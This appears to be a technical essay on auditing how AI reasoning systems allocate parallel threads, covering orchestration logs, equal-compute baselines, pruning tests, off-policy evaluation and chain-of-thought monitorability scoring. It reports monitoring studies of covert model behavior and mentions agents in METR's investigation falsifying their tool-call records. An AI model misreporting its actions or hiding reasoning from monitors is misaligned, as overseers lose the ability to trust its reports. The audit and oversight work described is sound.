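OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models. Google DeepMind likewise called Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning harder to monitor than that of its past models, though still legible and informative. Davies and Bearman see companies' publishing such findings as evidence that disclosure is feasible.

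Outside evaluators who get access to raw reasoning may not be able to publish what they read. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 excerpts to protect its intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others.

Rules based on compute don't require developers to disclose how they divide inference compute among threads. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the thresholds in the EU AI Act, a revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and found that all of them apply to training compute. A developer can therefore raise the number of threads per problem from 10 to 10,000 without getting any closer to the EU threshold of 10^25 operations.

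### Where parallel threads help an auditor

Forks and joins are discrete events that software can record. ThreadWeaver's outlines and the tasks that Kimi K2.5's orchestrator gives its agents are separate pieces of text, which an operator can store with the time, the parent thread and the text returned at the join. A change of approach within a single chain is harder to find, because it may be half a sentence in the middle of 20,000 tokens.

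Such a record shows what the system decided and much of the information it had. An auditor can also spot some failures without interpreting the model's reasoning, such as two threads with the same instructions or a thread whose result never appears in the parent thread's text.

Generating text in parallel doesn't necessarily make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that a diffusion model, which works on a whole block of text at once, was about as monitorable as an ordinary Gemma model. The researchers caution that this may be because the model still wrote its blocks one after another. Its reasoning was also shorter, which would normally make it harder to monitor.

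The most direct evidence for parallel threads comes from Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*. They trained a model based on Qwen3.5-27B to handle ten streams of text in parallel. One stream carries the input, another carries the visible answer, and the other eight carry internal thoughts, each with an assigned role. At every step the model can add a token to each of its output streams, and each new token can draw on everything written so far in all ten. They trained it on 3,864 synthetic conversations that leading models wrote as tables. They also trained a smaller version from Qwen3-8B.

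They used a language model as the judge to compare both models with the originals. Some test prompts could lead the model to conclude that someone was monitoring it. Others tried to elicit one of six kinds of covert behavior, which a monitor then had to identify from the reasoning. A third set described everyday situations with a concern the model ought to notice, such as a medical risk.

| Measure | Qwen3-8B | 8B with streams | Qwen3.5-27B | 27B with streams |
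|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions possible monitoring | 37% | 84% | 90% | 96% |
| Mentions it only internally | 37% | 58% | 78% | 74% |
| Monitor identifies the covert behavior | 30% | 43% | 26% | 44% |
| Raises the relevant concern only internally | 7% | 42% | 6% | 44% |

The increase in concerns raised internally is large, and the 95% confidence intervals are far apart at both sizes. For the 27-billion-parameter model, they are 0% to 14% without streams and 30% to 58% with them. The result for covert behavior is less certain because the intervals overlap at both sizes (14% to 38% versus 30% to 58% for the larger model). Even with streams, the monitor was wrong more than half the time. Su and colleagues say the stream models are more monitorable on all four measures, but the larger model's score on the second measure fell from 78% to 74%.

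The gains may come from the training conversations instead of the parallel format. The original models had not been trained on those conversations, which may have contained many examples of concerns in the internal streams. In their security tests, Su and colleagues used a fairer baseline, a single-stream model trained on the same data. Using that baseline here would show how much the streams contribute.

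Some of these gains have drawbacks for users. A model scores higher on the last measure when it notices a risk but leaves it out of its answer, which helps only an auditor who can read the internal streams.

The number of streams is fixed, so the model never decides whether to open or close one. Su and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the model doesn't have to learn when to branch. A controller that decides when to branch could record its reasons for each decision in an extra stream, but those reasons would need the same faithfulness tests as any other written reasoning.

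## How to audit an allocation controller

An audit starts with the record, which the other tests draw on, and ends with the readability of the threads' reasoning.

### Record every decision

Zhang proposes recording a run as a graph called an orchestration trace. Each node is an event, such as the start of an agent, a message, a tool call or a merge, and is labelled with the agent, its role and the content. Links show which event led to which. An ordinary log sorted by time mixes entries from parallel threads, and a reader can't always tell which results a merge used.

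The published schema requires run and task identifiers, events, links, rewards and costs. The text of prompts and tool results can stay in a separate store, with only a reference to it in the trace. An operator can therefore share the structure and cost of a run without sharing customers' data.

An allocation audit needs more than Zhang specifies, including an event type for the scheduler and a required field for the probability of an action. The table shows a fuller record for the earlier example of a 2,000-token opening and three threads.

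| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Fork | The parent opens threads 1, 2 and 3 after token 2,000 |
| Task text | The complete instruction for each thread |
| Budget | At most 6,000 tokens per thread |
| Controller input | The exact vote counts, confidence scores or context |
| Action | Open three threads, out of a permitted range of zero to eight |
| Action probability | 0.62 |
| Prune | Thread 1 ends at token 1,000 because its confidence is below the threshold |
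| Join message | The text that the parent receives from each thread |
| Scheduler event | Thread 2 waits four seconds for a place in the batch |

The serving software should store the controller's input when the decision is made, because a later rerun may produce slightly different confidence scores. The entries should come from this software rather than the agents' own accounts, since some agents in METR's investigation had falsified their records of tool calls.

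A program can calculate some measures directly from such a record. For example, Zhang defines protocol overhead as the share of tokens used for orchestration, messages and tool management. Other measures, such as the share of agents' actions that are relevant to the task, also need a judge.

According to Zhang, Moonshot has not released full traces for Kimi K2.5, and its Swarm Bench is closed to outside auditors. The developers of Codex and Claude Code disclose even less. Outsiders therefore can't check what input a controller in these systems had, how likely it was to make the choice it did, or which threads it ended.

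### Compare the controller with simple rules at equal compute

A controller that opens more threads will often solve more problems even if it distributes them badly. Zhang warns that a benchmark that reports only task success can't show whether a gain came from better coordination or more compute. The auditor therefore has to compare the controller with simple allocation rules that are given the same resources.

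Suppose a controller uses 48,000 tokens per problem, with a critical path of 8,000. A vote over six threads of 8,000 tokens each matches both figures, but a single chain can match only one. A chain of 48,000 tokens uses the same compute but takes six times as long, while a chain of 8,000 takes the same time with a sixth of the compute. The auditor should run both chains, since the longer one matters to a builder who pays for compute and the shorter one to a builder who has to respond quickly.

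The next step is to force the thread count. In the following example, half the problems have a 90% chance of success per thread and the other half 20%. All threads are equally long, and a program can check the answers without error.

| Allocation | Coverage, easy half | Coverage, hard half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thread for every problem | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Six threads for every problem | over 0.999 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
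| Controller: two threads for easy problems, ten for hard ones | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| The controller's thread counts, assigned at random | 0.995 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

The controller beats a single thread by 39 percentage points. Running six threads on every problem uses the same compute as the controller and beats a single thread by 32 points, so 32 of the 39 points come from extra compute and the other 7 from better allocation. Pan and colleagues forced a thread count in this way to show that reinforcement learning had mainly taught their model to open more threads.

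The last row tests whether the controller can tell problems apart by difficulty. Assigning thread counts at random does worse than giving every problem six threads, because the extra threads on some problems help less than the missing threads would have helped on others. If a controller beats random assignment but not the fixed six, it has learned something about difficulty, though not enough to justify varying the number of threads.

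The comparison must include all the compute the controller uses. *CoT2-Meta* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) counts calls for evaluation, verification, repair and control toward the budget, as well as the reasoning itself. If a controller bases its decision on the agreement among four threads, the auditor should count all four, even if the system then discards three.

Token counts from a commercial API may be too unreliable for an audit. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared a single agent with a team of agents working in sequence, and requested the same thinking budget for both. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on FRAMES, a set of questions that require several facts, the team scored 46.2% at a budget of 100 tokens and the single agent scored 33.3%. But the team also wrote an average of 527 words of visible text, compared with 138 for the single agent.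 At a budget of 1,000 tokens, the single agent led by 55.1% to 50.7%. The paper calls the API's token counts unreliable and matches the requested budgets instead, so it is unclear how much compute each system actually used. An auditor with access to the server can count the tokens there.

The unit of comparison can also change the result. *PACE* (2026), which is unrelated to the scheduler of the same name, examines two studies that disagree about teams of agents. One study matched the systems on iterations and the other on thinking tokens. *PACE* attributes the disagreement to this difference and to the tasks, which were coding and terminal work in the first study and questions in the second. One iteration can contain any number of tokens, so equal iterations don't guarantee equal compute.

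An audit should measure running time separately from token use. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens as multi-agent runs, yet the multi-agent scenarios took the longest. A comparison by tokens alone would have missed that delay. The two groups had different tasks, so the result is weak evidence about which design is better.

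### Let some pruned threads finish

To find out what pruning loses, the operator can let a random sample of the pruned threads run to the end. Their answers must not affect the live result.

Suppose a controller has pruned 1,000 threads and the operator continues 50 of them. If 4 of the 50 reach the correct answer, then an estimated 8% of the pruned threads, or about 80, would have reached it if continued. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 19%, or about 20 to 190 threads. Continuing 200 threads and finding 16 correct would give the same estimate with a narrower interval of about 5% to 13%.

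The test uses much less compute than pruning saves. If threads have an average of 6,000 tokens left when they are pruned, pruning 1,000 threads saves 6 million tokens, and continuing 50 of them for the test uses 300,000.

The selection has to be random. If engineers continue only the threads that look promising, the estimate will be too high. The interval also assumes that the threads are independent, but threads on the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. A sample of 50 threads from 50 problems therefore provides more information than 50 threads from 5 problems.

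The 8% figure is meaningful only in comparison with the share of kept threads that were correct. If that share is 60%, the controller's signal separates good threads from bad ones well, but if it is only 10%, the controller did little better than pruning at random.

Pruning a correct thread also does no harm if the system gives the right answer anyway. To measure lost accuracy, the operator can turn pruning off for a random share of problems and record when the controller would have ended each thread. The same run then gives two answers, one from all the threads and one from those the controller would have kept. This doesn't work for ParaTempo, which replaces pruned threads with copies of others, so an auditor would have to run the system separately with and without pruning.

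### Compare stopping with continuing

A similar test applies to the decision to stop. Chu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning*, paused single chains every 256 tokens. At each pause they obtained an answer immediately, and then four more answers after separate continuations of 256 tokens from exactly the same text. They define the value of continuing as

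value = 1,000 × (share of continuations that are correct − S) ÷ average tokens per continuation

where S is 1 if the immediate answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the immediate answer is wrong, two of the four continuations are correct and each takes 280 tokens on average, the value is 1,000 × 0.5 ÷ 280, or about 1.8 per thousand tokens. If the immediate answer is correct and one continuation spoils it, the value is about −0.9.

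The study used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH-500. The table gives the results for single continuations on problems set aside for the final test.

| Model | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.6% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 18.9% | 1.9% |

At the rates for Qwen3-8B, once more than about 95% of the immediate answers are correct, continuing every chain spoils more answers than it repairs, so it isn't worthwhile even with unlimited compute.

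These results suggest another baseline, a simple rule built by Chu and colleagues that estimates the chance that the current answer is wrong and combines it with average rates of repair and damage. A controller can seem effective because it detects wrong answers, but a wrong answer justifies more compute only if the model can repair it. The controllers Chu and colleagues tested also estimated which errors were repairable, but this added little.

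Better prediction may still be possible. When the researchers ranked checkpoints by the known results of three continuations and scored the choice on a fourth, allocation improved for the DeepSeek model, but the gain for Qwen3-8B was inconclusive. A live controller can't use this method because it would have to run the continuations first, but the test shows how much a better signal could improve allocation.

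For agents, the effect of a decision may appear many steps later. *PORA* (2026) therefore compares pairs of runs, one with a short reasoning allowance at a given decision and one with a long allowance, on their final quality and all processing through the end of the run. A longer allowance can reduce total processing, for example when a better plan avoids failed tool calls later.

### Estimate other policies from the same logs

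With recorded action probabilities, an auditor can estimate how a different controller would have performed without running it. Statisticians call this off-policy evaluation. The basic method, inverse propensity weighting, gives more weight to logged decisions that the new controller would make more often:

estimated result = (1/n) × Σ rᵢ × P_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) ÷ P_old(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Here n is the number of logged decisions. For decision i, xᵢ is the controller's input, aᵢ is the action it took, and rᵢ is the result, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. P_old and P_new are the probabilities that the old and new controllers take action aᵢ.

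Suppose a controller faces 1,000 similar cases, stops in 80% of them and adds threads in the other 20%. It is correct in 560 of the 800 cases where it stops and in 160 of the 200 where it adds threads. To estimate the accuracy of a controller that adds threads half the time, the auditor weights each logged stop by 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 and each logged addition by 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. The estimate is (560 × 0.625 + 160 × 2.5) ÷ 1,000 = 75%. Because the weights are unequal, this estimate is only about as precise as one from 640 equally weighted cases.

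The method fails if the old controller never took the action in question. Liang and Kawaguchi's controller always picks the highest-scoring action, so its logs contain no alternatives to reweight for any given input. An operator can fix this by choosing at random among the permitted actions in, say, 5% of cases. With three actions, each of the two that the controller would not have picked then has a 1.7% chance of being chosen, which gives about 167 examples of each in 10,000 decisions.

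Random choices sometimes give users a worse answer. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, treats this as a trade-off. The logs should cover many actions, because the operator may not yet know which policies it will want to evaluate, but the system must still serve users well while collecting the logs.

Factors missing from the log can also bias the estimate. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) notes that the standard methods assume no unrecorded factor affects both the action and the outcome. If staff raise the thread limit by hand for customers with difficult problems and the log doesn't record this, wide runs will look less effective than they are.

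Long runs cause a further problem because the ratios multiply. If a run contains ten decisions and the new controller is twice as likely as the old one to make each of them, the run gets a weight of 2^10 = 1,024 and can dominate the estimate. Operators often cap the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biased. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) set a cap of 50, which affected at most 0.29% of cases. That study evaluated each conversation turn separately and did not claim an unbiased estimate for whole conversations.

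Orchestrators are even harder to audit because their actions include free text. A new orchestrator would almost never write exactly the same task descriptions as the old one, so nearly every weight would be close to zero. *The Replay Gap* (2026) found a related error in tests that use logs to judge switching models during an agent's run. The agent would have reached different states after the switch, so the rest of the logged run no longer applies.

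Off-policy estimates therefore suit short decisions from a fixed list, such as whether to stop or how many threads to open. They are most useful when reruns are impractical, for example because each run takes hours. For short problems with an answer key, running the new controller is simpler and more reliable.

### Change one input at a time

An auditor can test why a controller made a choice by changing one input, keeping the others fixed and checking whether the allocation changes. This takes almost no compute when the controller is a small network. For example, the auditor can take a logged decision, raise the verifier's score in steps and note where the action switches from "expand" to "trust".

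The changed input must still describe a possible situation. With four threads, the share that agrees with the majority can be 50% or 75% but not 60%, and a network's response to an impossible value is weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

When the controller is a language model, the auditor can test it by changing the prompt. In Moonshot's example with 32 videos, the orchestrator cited a file that recommended parallel agents. Repeating the run without that file would show whether the orchestrator still creates 32 agents. The auditor can also reword the task without changing its meaning, remove an example that uses a certain number of agents, or state a different token budget.

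Each version needs many runs, but the auditor can end each run at the first fork, because the test concerns the allocation and not the final answer. If the model forks in 80 of 100 runs with the original prompt and 60 of 100 with the changed one, the difference is about three times its standard error. The auditor also needs a control, such as a rewording of similar length that should have no effect. If the control changes the fork rate just as much, the model is probably sensitive to wording in general and not to the input in question.

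This test can show that an input affects the allocation, even if the model's written reasoning never mentions it, but not that the input is the only cause. As with duplicate threads, removing one input may change nothing if another has the same effect, so the auditor should also try removing both.

### Change the model's internal activations

Researchers have also altered activations directly to test what controls a model's effort. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies a direction in the activations linked to reasoning length. Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations changed the number of reasoning tokens but not the length of the final answer. Larger negative multiples made the reasoning progressively shorter, and accuracy generally fell too.

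That experiment is about how long a single chain runs. None of the studies discussed so far probes or alters activations to explain why a model opens parallel threads. The closest evidence is the activation direction that induces or suppresses tool calls.

A test for forking could follow the same steps. A researcher would compare activations just before the fork marker with activations at similar points where the model continued in one chain, then add or subtract the difference while the model works on new problems. This should change the fork rate more than a random direction of the same size does. The result would identify something inside the model that influences forking, but the researcher would still have to find out which features of a problem activate it.

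### Score whether people can follow the reasoning

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score a model's reasoning on two scales from 0 to 4:

- Legibility measures whether the user can follow the reasoning. Gibberish scores 0, and so does reasoning in a different language from the prompt.
- Coverage measures whether the reasoning contains every step the user would need to reach the same answer. This is a different meaning from coverage as the chance that at least one thread is correct.

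A language model assigns the scores using a published prompt. The method uses only correct answers to problems hard enough to require written reasoning, so that a model's confusion on problems it can't solve doesn't lower its score.

The researchers checked the rater by damaging good reasoning. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language sharply lowered the legibility score, and deleting important steps lowered the coverage score. They then tested five reasoning models from 2025, which scored 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum for legibility and 95.3% to 99.4% for coverage.

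The coverage score has to be adapted for parallel threads, and the paper doesn't test this adaptation. A thread that solves one part of a problem lacks the steps in the other threads, so it would get a low score on its own even if the threads together include every step. The auditor can instead score the parent's context and then the complete record of all threads. If coverage is 2 for the parent's context and 4 for the complete record, the threads produced the reasoning but the join left much of it out of the parent's context.

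Emmons and colleagues say that their method doesn't test whether the reasoning is faithful or whether a model is trying to evade a monitor, so a high score doesn't settle either question. The scores also exclude wrong answers, which are often the runs that an auditor most wants to understand. The coverage scale rates only the steps toward the answer, so a complete proof scores 4 even if nothing in it explains why the model opened five threads. An auditor could rewrite the scale to cover that decision, but would have to check the rater again with examples where the explanation is missing.

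### What each test costs and answers

The table matches the tests to the four audit questions.

| Test | Main cost | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Storage and changes to the software | What it decided and what information it had |
| Equal-compute comparison | A full set of runs for each simple rule | What would have happened otherwise, on average for the whole controller |
| Continued pruned threads | The remaining tokens of a small sample | What would have happened without pruning |
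| Stopping against continuing | Several continuations at each checkpoint | What would have happened with a little more reasoning |
| Off-policy estimate | Little compute, but some random decisions in live use | What would have happened under another policy, if the logs cover its actions |
| Changed inputs | Almost nothing for a small network; often hundreds of partial runs for a language model | Why, for the inputs tested |
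| Changed activations | Access to the weights, and research time | Why, in part |
| Legibility and coverage | One rating by a language model per record | None directly; it shows whether people can use the written reasoning as evidence |

A buyer without access to the logs can still compare the product against simple allocation rules on their own problems, at equal price and waiting time. They can also test whether rewording a task changes the bill. The other tests require logs, model weights or raw reasoning, so a buyer who needs those tests should ask for access before signing a contract.
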